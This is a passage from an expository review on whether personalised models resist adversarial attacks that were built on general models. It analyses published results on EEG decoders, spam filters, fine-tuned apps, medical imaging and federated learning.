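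The tests between people are ambiguous for the same reason. Templates made for one patient almost never worked on another patient's P300 speller, but this could have been because the signals changed or because the decoder did. Flicker templates usually worked across users, but those users all shared a decoder, so only the signals changed. *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers for Communication* (2020) proposed adding user-specific features to flicker spellers to stop attacks from transferring between users, but did not test the idea.

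### More recent attacks on brain-signal decoders

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) attacked decoders built on publicly released EEG networks. The attacker had the public network and 20 labelled examples of each class, but no access to the finished decoder. The paper tested decoders trained on other people's data and decoders trained on the same person's data, using FGSM with the same $\epsilon$ throughout.

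Averaged over three public networks and two ways of adapting them, the conditional attack success rates went in different directions:

- For imagined movements, the rate was 47% with decoders trained on other people and 72% with decoders trained on the same person.
- For emotions, it was 41% and 46%.
- For epileptic seizures, it was 38% and 19%.

Differences in clean accuracy do not fully explain the movement results. Among the decoders whose whole network was retrained, those trained on other people averaged 54% clean accuracy and those trained on the same person averaged 52%, but the success rates were 28% and 53%, respectively.

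Differences in the test inputs may explain why movement decoders appeared easier to fool, and seizure decoders harder to fool, after personal training. The tests on decoders trained on other people used all of a person's recordings, while the tests on personal decoders used a tenth of them for movements and emotions and 70% for seizures. The attacker's examples also changed, from other people's recordings to the victim's own. The source of those examples appears to matter. In the tests on decoders of imagined movement trained on other people, 20 examples per class from the same dataset reduced balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) by 20 points on average, while 74 per class from one person in a different dataset reduced it by 17 points.

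The seizure result is also harder to interpret because about 91% of the recordings contain no seizure. One decoder trained on other people had 86% clean accuracy but only 56% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. An attack success rate counted over its correct answers therefore mostly measures how easily the attack causes false alarms rather than missed seizures. Cong and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, which avoids this weighting towards seizure-free recordings but still includes mistakes the decoders make without an attack.

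### When the inputs come from strangers

The opposite shift can make a personalised model look more vulnerable than it is. If an attacker starts with a stranger's recording, the model may misread it before the attacker alters anything. In the eight-cell example, the personalised monitor misreads 40% of the population's unaltered recordings. The federated learning study by Kim and colleagues lacks this baseline error rate for unaltered inputs, which makes its results harder to interpret.

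Such mistakes are common in brain-signal decoding. *Overcoming subject variability in P300 decoding based on quantification by deep learning* reports that the size, timing and shape of the P300 signal vary widely between people, and a decoder optimised for one person often performs poorly on another. The same can happen when users have different mixes of classes. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared personalised image classifiers as the mix of classes was made more uneven between clients. For three existing methods, accuracy rose on each client's own data but fell on a test set with all classes equally represented.

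In an extreme case, Peretti and colleagues removed one activity from each person's training data and then tested the purely local models on that activity. Every model scored zero. If the researchers had altered those recordings and counted every wrong answer as a success, even a useless attack could have scored 100%. The conditional success rate would have been undefined, because there were no correct answers to change.

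An attack on an identity check normally starts from a stranger's recording. Tapal and Bagley made a template of each enrolled person's typical brain activity. The attacker altered someone else's recording and submitted it under the enrolled person's name, choosing among eight types of alteration by watching which ones the system accepted. If a system already accepts most unaltered recordings from impostors, altering them may not help the attacker and may even reduce the chance of success. Tapal and Bagley point out that a real attacker would then submit the recording unaltered.

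## Why an attack built on one model may fail on a personalised one

Training a heart monitor's model on one wearer's data changes its weights, so an altered input that moves the general model's score across the threshold may move the personalised model's score less, or in a harmless direction. How much this protects the wearer depends on how similar the two models remain and how strongly the personalised one reacts to changes in its input.

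### The first-order rule

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a simple rule that keeps these two influences apart. Let $\ell$ be the loss of the target model and $\hat\ell$ the loss of the source model, on which the attacker builds the attack. For a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$, the target's loss is approximately

$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^{\top} \nabla \ell(x)$$

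The attacker doesn't have the target's gradient $\nabla \ell$ and uses the source's gradient instead. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the change to $\epsilon$, the best choice against the source is a step of full length along its gradient, $\delta = \epsilon \nabla\hat\ell / \lVert\nabla\hat\ell\rVert$. Substituting this into the approximation gives the rise in the target's loss:

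$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \times \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \times \cos\theta$$

Here $\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert$ is the size of the target's input gradient, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer. The size of the source's gradient does not appear in the formula because the attacker uses only its direction. An attack built on the target itself always has a cosine of 1, so differences between the models do not protect against it.

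With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a direct attack on a general model whose gradient has size 2 adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$ to its loss. If a personalised model also has a gradient of size 2, the same attack adds 0.9 to its loss when the cosine between the two gradients is 0.9, and 0.3 when the cosine is 0.3. If personalising the model lowers the cosine to 0.3 but also doubles the gradient to 4, the transferred attack adds 0.6 and a direct attack adds 2.0. The personalised model is then safer than the general one against an outsider who has only the general model, but weaker against anyone who obtains the personalised one.

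The rule also fits the two linear monitors described earlier. Their gradients have a cosine of 0.1, and the transferred attack moved the personalised score a tenth as far as the direct attack did. That example used the max-norm, which slightly changes how gradient size and alignment are measured, but the ratio is the same.

The rule predicts a rise in loss, which may not be enough to change the label. It also relies on a straight-line approximation, which gets less accurate as the change grows or the loss surface curves. In some of Demontis and colleagues' experiments with poisoned training data, attacks built on a substitute did more damage than direct ones, which would be impossible if the approximation held. They note that others had seen the same with altered inputs, and explain that a smoother source model can help the attacker avoid poor solutions where a direct attack gets stuck. This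 may also explain why the attack templates for the brain–computer speller worked better on a second decoder than on the one they were designed for.

### Measuring how far two models diverge

The cosine in the rule is a measure of divergence called gradient alignment. Researchers calculate it for each input and average the results. Demontis and colleagues tested it on classifiers that tell a handwritten 8 from a 9, training the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images. The better two models' gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. A developer who has both models can calculate alignment quickly without running any attack, but an outsider can't because the calculation requires the target's gradient.

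In the same experiments, attacks built on simple, strongly regularised classifiers (ones discouraged during training from fitting every detail of the data) transferred better on average, because the loss surfaces of these classifiers changed less from one sample of training data to another. A dishonest user's personalised model, trained on a few of that user's recordings, might therefore be a worse source of attacks than the public general model.

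Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measure divergence by the distance between decision boundaries. From an input $x$, they move in a straight line in a direction $d$ of length 1 until the model $f$ changes its answer:

$$D(f, x, d) = \min\{t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \neq f(x)\}$$

The inter-boundary distance, $|D(f_1, x, d) - D(f_2, x, d)|$, is the difference between how far an input $x$ is from each model's decision boundary in the same direction $d$. It can be measured in a random direction, towards the nearest input of another class, or in the direction of an attack on the source model $f_1$. The attack direction matters for transfer because a change that goes past the source's boundary by more than the inter-boundary distance will normally cross the boundary of the target model $f_2$ too.

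In the worked example, suppose that a rise of 0.9 in the loss changes either model's answer. An attacker who moves along the general model's gradient reaches that model's boundary at $0.9 / 2 = 0.45$. The personalised model has a gradient of 4 and a cosine of 0.3, so its boundary in the same direction is at $0.9 / (4 \times 0.3) = 0.75$, which makes the inter-boundary distance 0.30. A budget of 0.5 fools only the general model, but slightly more than 0.75 fools both. An attacker who has the personalised model and follows its own gradient needs only $0.9 / 4 = 0.225$. As long as the cosine is above zero, a large enough budget therefore overcomes the protection. Demontis and colleagues also point out that attacks that use the whole budget transfer better than those that stop just over the source model's boundary.

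Tramèr and colleagues tested models on handwritten digits and Android malware and found that the boundaries of two models were usually closer to each other than to the input, which explains why attacks transfer so often. But two accurate, fragile models don't always share their weaknesses. On a variant of the digit dataset that the researchers built, attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. A personalised model could therefore, in principle, be fragile and still resist every attack built on the model it was adapted from.

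Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If one model errs on 5% of a wearer's recordings and another on 8%, they can disagree about whether a recording is normal on at most 13% of them. *TRS* (2021) argues that accurate classifiers have boundaries that lie close together where data are common, and that this remains true for altered inputs if the attack does not shift the distribution of inputs too far. A personalised monitor and a good general one should both be accurate on the wearer's typical recordings, which are the ones an attacker would normally alter. The models can disagree more on other people's recordings without harming the wearer, but this does not protect the wearer much.

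### Personal spam filters

The argument that personal models are hard to attack from outside dates back at least to the statistical spam filter. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described a filter that counted how often each word appeared in one user's spam and ordinary mail, using about 4,000 messages of each. It used these counts to estimate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. For each new message, the filter combined the 15 word probabilities furthest from 0.5 and blocked the message if the result exceeded 0.9. Graham reported that, on his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

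Graham received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so in his spam filter the word worked almost like a password. A spammer writing to millions of people would not know to include it. Graham suggested giving new users a shared "seed filter" and letting their own mail retrain it. Spammers could tune a message to pass the seed filter, but that would not guarantee that it passed the many different filters retrained from it. In present terms, he expected an attack built on the general model to transfer badly to the personalised ones. Filters with fixed, shared rules lacked this defence, and Graham wrote elsewhere that sophisticated spammers already tested their messages on popular ones before sending them.

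One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to include "perl", "python" and "morris", the name of a friend. He thought the filter of someone with different interests and friends would probably have caught it. His personal vocabulary made the filter hard to beat, but less so for a spammer who knew it.

Attackers could learn that vocabulary from feedback. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks on the POPFile filter that he presented in 2004. When he added random words to a spam message without feedback, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then added a remote image that reported when a message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the words in the successful messages. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. Blocking remote images prevents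 this feedback.

Graham-Cumming may have needed fewer than 10,000 messages. Montanaro (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, remarked that Graham-Cumming could have taken the words from his own web pages and public posts. Another contributor had occasionally seen spammers reply to a target's public post and keep its full text, which would almost certainly contain words the target's filter trusted. They added that this takes far more effort than sending one message to millions of addresses. Personalisation may therefore discourage mass attacks but do much less to stop an attacker interested in one particular person.

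In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how much feedback from a spam filter helps an attacker. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Without feedback, they chose words that were frequent in ordinary English text but rare in spam, and adding 150 or fewer of these words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. When they could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough.

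The method that uses test messages starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. The attacker changes the accepted message word by word to resemble the blocked one, until changing one more word gets it blocked. The attacker then tries adding each word in a dictionary to this barely blocked message and keeps the words that get it accepted. This requires many queries but no knowledge of the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek give efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers more generally.

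Lowd and Meek had too few labelled messages per user to train personal filters, so all their filters were general. Their results show that queries help an attacker, but not how much worse the 150 guessed words would have done against a filter trained on one person's mail. Graham-Cumming's 0.04% figure doesn't show this either, because it is for random words, which Lowd and Meek found useless against general filters too.

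Some proposed defences relied on keeping the filter different from anything the attacker could guess or remember. Graham-Cumming reports that Stern, Mason and Shepherd suggested in 2004 that filters treat common words as neutral and trust only words that an outsider is unlikely to associate with the individual. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining worked well. Even so, Zdziarski wrote in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) that filter authors had expected adaptive filters to spare them a cat-and-mouse game with spammers, but had ended up in one anyway.

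### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Graham's seed filter would matter less as a user's own mail accumulated, but a fine-tuned neural network usually keeps much more of the model it started from.

The effect on the gradient is easiest to see when the developer retrains only the last layer. Call the outputs of the frozen layers the features, $h(x)$. The input gradient of any model built on them is

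$$\nabla_x \ell = J(x)^{\top} \nabla_h \ell$$

The matrix $J(x)$, which measures how much each feature responds to each input value, is the same in the parent and all its descendants. Only $\nabla_h \ell$, which comes from the retrained layer, differs. If the features respond strongly to only a few kinds of change in the input, the gradients of all the descendants lie largely in the same few directions, so they are more likely to align closely. Fine-tuning every layer also changes $J$, though brief training with small steps may not change it much.

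In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) showed that attackers can exploit this inheritance in commercial apps. They extracted 267 neural networks from 62,822 Android apps. After setting aside 182 identical ones, they found that 43 of the other 85 closely matched the structure of a public pre-trained model. They chose ten that developers had fine-tuned from versions of MobileNet, a public image classifier, for purposes such as identifying plants, products or skin cancers. They ran 11 kinds of attack on these ten models, using ten images found online for each model.

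Attacks built on the identified parent had an average success rate of 0.23 over all the images, compared with 0.07 for attacks built on a randomly chosen pre-trained model. Success also rose with similarity to the parent, with a correlation of 0.93. Huang and colleagues measured similarity by the longest unbroken run of layers with identical parameters. The attack success rate was highest, at 0.57, for the skin-cancer model, which was 98% similar to its parent, and lowest, at 0.04, for a model for detecting spoiled fruit, which was 30% similar.

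The correlation probably overstates the effect. Huang and colleagues do not give the models' accuracy on the unaltered images, but some models seem to misread several of them even without an attack. Of the 11 attacks built on random models, ten had a success rate of exactly 0.3 on the skin-cancer model, and all 11 had a rate of 0.2 on a model that identifies Pokémon characters. We would expect these rates if the two models already got three and two of the ten images wrong, respectively. Subtracting each model's rate under the random-model attacks lowers the correlation with similarity to about 0.76. Knowing the parent still raised the success rate against all ten models, by 4 to 26 percentage points, but these figures are rough because there were only ten images per model.

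### Shared pre-training and private data in medical imaging

When a hospital fine-tunes a public network on its own patients' images, attackers may have the same pre-trained network but not the images. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of shared pre-training and data in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained networks to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, abnormalities in chest X-rays, and cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. Some networks started with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and others with random weights. The researchers built FGSM and PGD attacks on a separate source network, without access to the target, and used the same small $\epsilon$ throughout.

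The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the target model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The target and source models had the same network design and training images.

| Target's starting weights | Source's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
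| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On retinal photographs, attacks between two pre-trained networks left the target with an AUC of 0.00, meaning that it ranked practically every diseased image below every healthy one. Attacks between two randomly initialised networks left an AUC of 0.44. Greater sensitivity in the pre-trained targets could explain that difference, but not why the same targets kept an AUC of 0.80 against sources that had started from random weights. The gap between 0.00 and 0.80 points to a difference in alignment between source and target, or in the quality of the source. Source quality can't be the whole explanation, because pre-trained sources did less damage than randomly initialised ones when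 the target was randomly initialised. In all three fields, attacks worked better when source and target had the same kind of starting weights.

Pre-training did not always increase transfer, however. On lymph-node images, attacks between two pre-trained networks did less damage than attacks between two randomly initialised ones. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pre-training increased transfer most where it most improved clean performance, and it did not improve clean performance on lymph-node images. They suggest that networks keep more of their ImageNet features when those features are useful. Their results also held when source and target had different designs, at least when comparing two pre-trained networks with two randomly initialised ones, so identical starting weights can't be the only cause of the similarity.

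To study the effect of private training data, the team split each training set into two halves with no patients in common and started all the networks from random weights. Against the same retina targets, attacks built on source networks trained on the target's half left an AUC of 0.44, while attacks built on sources trained on the other half left 0.56. When the sources had only half as many images from that other half, the AUC was 0.75. For lymph-node images, the corresponding figures were 0.41, 0.67 and 0.65. Different training data protected the target even though both halves came from the same population. Recordings from one patient or one hospital would probably differ more from the attacker's data than these random halves differed from each other.

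Bortsova and colleagues also tested something close to the hospital's situation, training the target networks on a tenth of one half of the data and the source networks on all of the other half. The AUC of a pre-trained retina network with about 3,900 training images of its own fell from 0.88 to 0.13, so private data gave it little protection. The equivalent network without pre-training fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but it was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The lymph-node networks give better evidence of protection because they performed reasonably well before the attack. Their AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.73 with pre-training and from 0.81 to 0.78 without it.

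None of these tests included a direct attack, so they don't show how the networks would fare if their parameters leaked. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems reduce their use of standard pre-trained networks and public data, but only alongside other defences and if performance does not suffer much. On retinal photographs, performance was considerably worse without pre-training, with an AUC of 0.86 instead of 0.94.

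The 2026 attacks by Cong, Liu and Wu on brain-signal decoders also started from a public parent network. More extensive retraining seems to have made the decoders harder to fool. Among decoders of imagined movements, the attacks succeeded less often against those whose whole network had been retrained than on average across both ways of adapting it.

### How attackers can overcome divergence

An attacker who obtains the personalised model's parameters no longer has to rely on transfer. In the worked example, the attack then raises the loss by 2.0 instead of 0.6. Models stored on phones are especially exposed. Huang and colleagues extracted the models they studied by decompiling the apps, and cite earlier research in which only 47 of 120 popular apps took measures to protect their models. A leak of one wearer's model does less damage overall than a leak of a general model that everyone uses,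 but the harm to that wearer is no smaller.

An attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters can query it instead, if they can see its answers. Graham-Cumming needed 10,000 messages to learn one spam filter, but the recent query attacks that NIST describes often need far fewer. A remote attacker may be unable to submit even one recording to somebody else's heart monitor, whereas a wearer who wants to fool an insurer has the device at hand.

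An attacker who obtained some of the wearer's recordings, as a spammer might collect a target's public posts, could also fine-tune a copy of the general model to imitate the personalised one. The retina and lymph-node results suggest that this would improve transfer, since attacks built on models trained on the target model's own images did the most damage.

An attacker with several source models can combine them, for example by averaging their gradients after scaling each to length 1. What the sources have in common adds up, and their individual quirks partly cancel. If each of $k$ sources has cosine $c$ with the target, and any two sources have cosine $r$ with each other, the cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient is

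$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With $c = r = 0.3$, five sources raise the cosine from 0.30 to 0.45. For the personalised model with a gradient of size 4, the transferred attack then adds 0.9 to the loss instead of 0.6, which is enough to change the answer in the earlier example. Each further source helps less, and the cosine can never exceed 0.55. The gain is smaller if the sources resemble one another more than they resemble the target, as public models trained on the same data might. With $c = 0.3$ and $r = 0.6$, the limit is 0.39.

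## Measured attacks between the models of different people

If two people's models differ enough, an attack built on one should often fail on the other. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having every participant in a federated learning system attack every other. Their motivating example is a jointly trained spam filter, where a dishonest user writes a message that gets past their own copy and sends it to everyone else. The user behaves normally throughout training and computes the attack alone afterwards, so the server has nothing suspicious to detect.

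### Forty participants attack one another

Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), CelebA (celebrity photographs, which they sorted into 16 categories by smile, sex, glasses and hat) and a collection of real and fake news articles. They divided each dataset among 40 clients, which represented different people and held different mixes of data. The CIFAR-10 division was artificial, and its clients differed mainly in how many photographs of each category they held. The CelebA division was more realistic.

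For each dataset, the team trained one shared model with FedAvg, 40 separate models on local data only, and 40 personalised models with FedEM. Each FedEM model was a weighted mix of three shared components. For example, the weights might be 70%, 20% and 10% for one client and 10%, 20% and 70% for another.

Every client then attacked every other client by running ten steps of PGD on its own model, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5. The team also simulated an outsider who trains a separate FedAvg model from a different random seed and uses it to attack. For the news articles, the attacker altered the numbers that BERT, a language model, computes from the text. A real attacker would have to find words that produce those numbers, which is harder.

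| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack by another participant | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shared (FedAvg) | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local only | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalised (FedEM) | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CelebA | Shared (FedAvg) | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | Local only | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| CelebA | Personalised (FedEM) | 81% | 13% | 26% |
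| Fake News | Shared (FedAvg) | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| Fake News | Local only | 79% | 23% | 48% |
| Fake News | Personalised (FedEM) | 76% | 26% | 48% |

On CIFAR-10, the local models appear by far the most resistant to attacks by other participants, with 33% accuracy under attack compared with 0% for the shared model, but they label only 38% of unaltered photographs correctly and so had little accuracy to lose. If attackers alter a share $q$ of the inputs, the shared model's accuracy is about $0.93 - 0.93q$ and a local model's is about $0.38 - 0.05q$. The local model is more accurate only when attackers alter more than 62% of its inputs. For the personalised model, the break-even point is 57%.

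CelebA gives better evidence that divergence between models protects them. The personalised models are slightly more accurate than the shared one on unaltered photographs (81% against 78%), so low clean accuracy can't explain why they keep 13% accuracy under attack by other participants while the shared model keeps 0%. The gain is small, though, and a minority of clients probably got most of it, because the standard deviation between clients was 20 percentage points, larger than the average. Attacks with more than ten steps might also lower accuracy further, since the accuracy of the personalised models in a separate CIFAR-10 test fell further as the attackers took more steps.

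In the news results, personal training did better than the shared model on every measure, including accuracy on unaltered articles, where the shared model did worst. FedEM, which combines shared components, did no better on this task than training each client's model alone. The two methods differed by 3 points or less, while clients varied by about 30 points.

In a supplementary experiment, Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, among 50 clients. Clean accuracy was similar for all three kinds of training, at 31% for the shared model, 29% for local models and 34% for FedEM. Attacks by other participants reduced accuracy to 1%, 4% and 3% respectively, and an outsider's attack reduced it to 2% for all three. Personalisation therefore added almost no robustness in the experiment where clean accuracy was most evenly matched.

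### How far the models diverged

Kim and colleagues measured divergence on CIFAR-10 using inter-boundary distance and gradient alignment, both described in the previous section. Their alignment score is 0 when gradients are identical and increases as they become less similar.

| Training | Inter-boundary distance, towards another class | Inter-boundary distance, in the attack direction | Gradient difference |
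|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (FedAvg) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised (FedEM) | 6.8 | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| Local only | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |

The order matches the attack results, with the most divergent models keeping the largest share of their clean accuracy. In the attack direction, the boundaries of two local models are on average 24 units apart, more than five times the attacker's budget, which fits with attacks having so little effect on them. For the personalised models, the average gap is 4.5, about equal to the budget. An attacker uses part of the budget to reach the boundary of their own model, so a gap of this size would stop the average attack if the victim's boundary were always the farther of the two. But the victim's boundary is often the nearer one, and the gap varies widely (standard deviation 4.8), so it is unsurprising that most attacks still succeeded.

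A large distance can also be a sign of a poor model. A network that gives the same few answers to almost every photograph has decision boundaries far from most inputs, and local models with 38% accuracy may partly behave this way.

### A missing baseline and unequal attackers

Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's own data, but each attack starts from the attacker's data. Their measurements therefore leave out the baseline mentioned earlier, the accuracy of the victim's model on the attacker's unaltered photographs.

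The shared model's average accuracy on attackers' unaltered photographs must equal its average on victims' photographs, which is 93% on CIFAR-10, because every client takes a turn as attacker and as victim and all use the same model. A personalised model is probably less accurate on other people's data than on its owner's. If the FedEM models label 50% of other clients' unaltered photographs correctly, the attack spoils about 74% of the correct answers, compared with the 83% implied by their clean accuracy of 76%. Using clean accuracy as the baseline therefore probably makes personalised models look more vulnerable than they are.

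Starting from the attacker's data fits a spammer, who sends their own messages, but not someone who tampers with a wearer's heart recordings.

The attackers also differ in what they know, since a participant can make a white-box attack on the shared model but only a grey-box attack on a personalised one. Comparing 0% with 13% therefore measures how much it helps to withhold some information from the attacker, and is little evidence of how sensitive the personalised model is. None of these experiments tests an attack that uses a personalised model's own parameters.

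FedEM's server sends all three components to every client, so an insider lacks only the victim's three weights. Since these add up to 1, the insider has to find only two of them. An attacker who tried every mixture in steps of 10% would have 66 candidate models. Kim and colleagues' attackers used their own mixtures instead of searching this way, so the 13% figure could overstate the protection against a more determined insider.

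The outsider's attacks give a fairer comparison in one respect, because the outsider has no parameters from either system. Under these attacks on CelebA, the personalised models keep 26% accuracy and the shared model keeps 13%. But the outsider's substitute was trained with FedAvg, like the shared model, so the gap may exist because the substitute resembled the shared model more.

### pFedDef

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a model more robust. The developer alters some training examples with an attack such as PGD, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them together with the unaltered ones. In federated adversarial training (FAT), every client does this and the server averages the results into one shared model.

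Kim and colleagues' own defence, pFedDef, does the same with FedEM. At regular intervals, each client attacks its own current mixture to produce altered versions of half its training data. The clients then continue FedEM training on the combined data. Raising the altered share beyond 30%, or using more than five PGD steps to make the examples, added little resistance.

Making these examples takes a lot of computation, and some devices can't do it. pFedDef lets stronger devices make extra examples for weaker ones that use the same components. Suppose two clients have equally large datasets and identical mixtures. One can't alter any of its data, and the other can alter up to 70%. If the second stopped at the target of 50%, only 25% of their combined data would be altered. If it alters the full 70%, the combined share rises to 35%. In the experiments, this sharing helped most when few clients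 had capacity to spare, and it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack by another participant | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, FAT | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalised, pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| CelebA | Shared, FAT | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| CelebA | Personalised, pFedDef | 78% | 35% | 61% |
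| Fake News | Shared, FAT | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| Fake News | Personalised, pFedDef | 79% | 52% | 53% |

The paper's claim of a 60% relative improvement in robustness comes from the rise from 30% to 48% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy falls by 14 points. On CelebA, accuracy under attack by other participants nearly doubles, from 18% to 35%, and clean accuracy is unchanged. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rises from 7% to 16%, while clean accuracy falls from 37% to 35%.

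The shared model keeps 8 to 15 points more accuracy than the personalised models against outsiders on all three datasets in the table, the reverse of the order against insiders. The personalised models do better against insiders largely because insiders know less about them than about the shared model. If a company could stop participants from reading the shared model's parameters, FAT might protect them better than pFedDef does. The comparison isn't quite decisive, because the outsider seems to have used an ordinary substitute without adversarial training, and a substitute closer to the target might have done more damage.

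When each participant trained a model alone with adversarial examples, the results were mixed. On CelebA, these local models kept 35% accuracy against attacks from other participants, the same as pFedDef, but their clean accuracy was only 58%. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 30% on clean inputs and 28% under attack.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of pFedDef's gain to greater divergence between models, because the average inter-boundary distance in the attack direction rose from 4.5 to 32.7. The other measures changed much less, with the gradient difference going from 0.78 to 0.85 and the distance towards another class from 6.8 to 8.8. A simpler explanation, which probably accounts for much of the gain, is that each model became more robust. Adversarial training pushes each model's boundary away from the inputs in the directions an attacker would choose, and this can also widen the gap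 between boundaries. If two boundaries at distances of 3 and 5 both move seven times farther out, to 21 and 35, the gap between them grows from 2 to 14 even though the models are no less alike in direction.

### More tuning and attackers who cooperate

On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues also tested a more common way to personalise models than FedEM. Each client takes the finished shared model and trains it further on local data. As this training made the models more different from each other, their resistance to other participants' attacks rose steadily, but clean accuracy eventually fell because the models overfitted. Extra tuning helped FedEM models a little and made almost no difference to pFedDef. A shared FAT model with enough local tuning was about as resistant as pFedDef, so ordinary fine-tuning may provide much of the benefit without a special algorithm.

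When the team gave clients more similar mixes of photographs, FedEM lost both clean accuracy and resistance to attack, as one would expect if its protection came from differences between clients. The resistance of pFedDef rose instead, which again suggests that it comes more from adversarial training.

In another test, up to three dishonest clients cooperated, each with data from a different one of the three underlying distributions. Each client computed a change to the same input, and they averaged the changes. Against FedEM, the attack worked better as more clients joined, much as the formula for combining source models in the previous section predicts. Three attackers together represented all three components, so this is the closest the study comes to testing an insider who covers the whole range of possible mixtures. pFedDef resisted the attack well even when all three cooperated.

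### Lorica and the private classifier

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the same combination of personalisation and adversarial training to large pre-trained networks. Each client freezes the original network and adds small trainable layers. The clients share their updates to these layers, but each keeps its own final classifying layer. In a second phase, a small gating network selects which layers to freeze or adjust for each client, to recover accuracy on clean inputs.

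To isolate the effect of the private classifier, Qi and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment in which they adversarially trained three sizes of image network on CIFAR-10, another set of everyday photographs and a set of traffic signs, using clients with different mixes of categories. Keeping the classifier private gave higher average accuracy across clients than sharing everything, both on clean images and under attack. However, each client's test data had the same mix of categories as its training data. A classifier that has learned which categories its client usually sees will get more answers right with or without an attacker, so part of the gain under attack may come from higher ordinary accuracy.

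The headline results have the same ambiguity. Qi and colleagues report best-case improvements over rival methods of 35.3% in robustness and 55.0% in clean accuracy.

In tests on a single model, training only the small added layers raised accuracy under attack from 59% to 62% for a medium-sized vision transformer and cut the number of trained parameters from 85 million to 1 million. For ResNet18, an older and smaller network, it lowered accuracy under attack from 54% to 47%.

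Lorica's threat model covers an attacker who has stolen the client's finished model and one who has only the public pre-trained network. A dishonest participant of the kind Kim and colleagues studied falls between the two, because they have the public network and the shared, adversarially trained layers, and lack only the victim's classifier and individual adjustments.

### Attackers who have data but no model

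In practice, participants may be unable to read the model they help to train. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) gives the example of Google's Gboard keyboard, which trains inside an app, so an attacker would have to break into the app or intercept its encrypted traffic. The paper therefore studies users who cooperate honestly during training, then pool their own data to train a substitute model from scratch. The target was an ordinary shared model, so the study measures how useful private data is to an attacker but does not test personalisation.

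Attacks made with a small share of the data usually transfer. With CIFAR-10 divided equally among 100 users, the introduction gives transfer rates of 70% for attackers with the data of 5 users and 80% for those with the data of 7. A stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack raises these to 81% and 85%. The abstract gives a rate of over 80% with only 3% of the data. The team shuffled the photographs before dividing them, so the attackers' data came from the same population as everyone else's. The team also found that spreading the data over more users, giving users less similar data and averaging their updates all reduced transfer.

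Li and colleagues calculate the transfer rate using only inputs that both models labelled correctly beforehand and on which the attack fooled the source model. They also stopped training early to match the models' clean accuracies, at 90% and 75% for two networks on CIFAR-10 and 55% for one on ImageNet200, a larger photograph collection. The table compares attacks between federated models and models trained centrally on all the data.

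| Source model → target model | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, small network | ImageNet200, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated → federated | 99.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Central → federated | 71.9% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Central → central | 91.5% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Federated → central | 97.7% | 71.8% | 86.7% |

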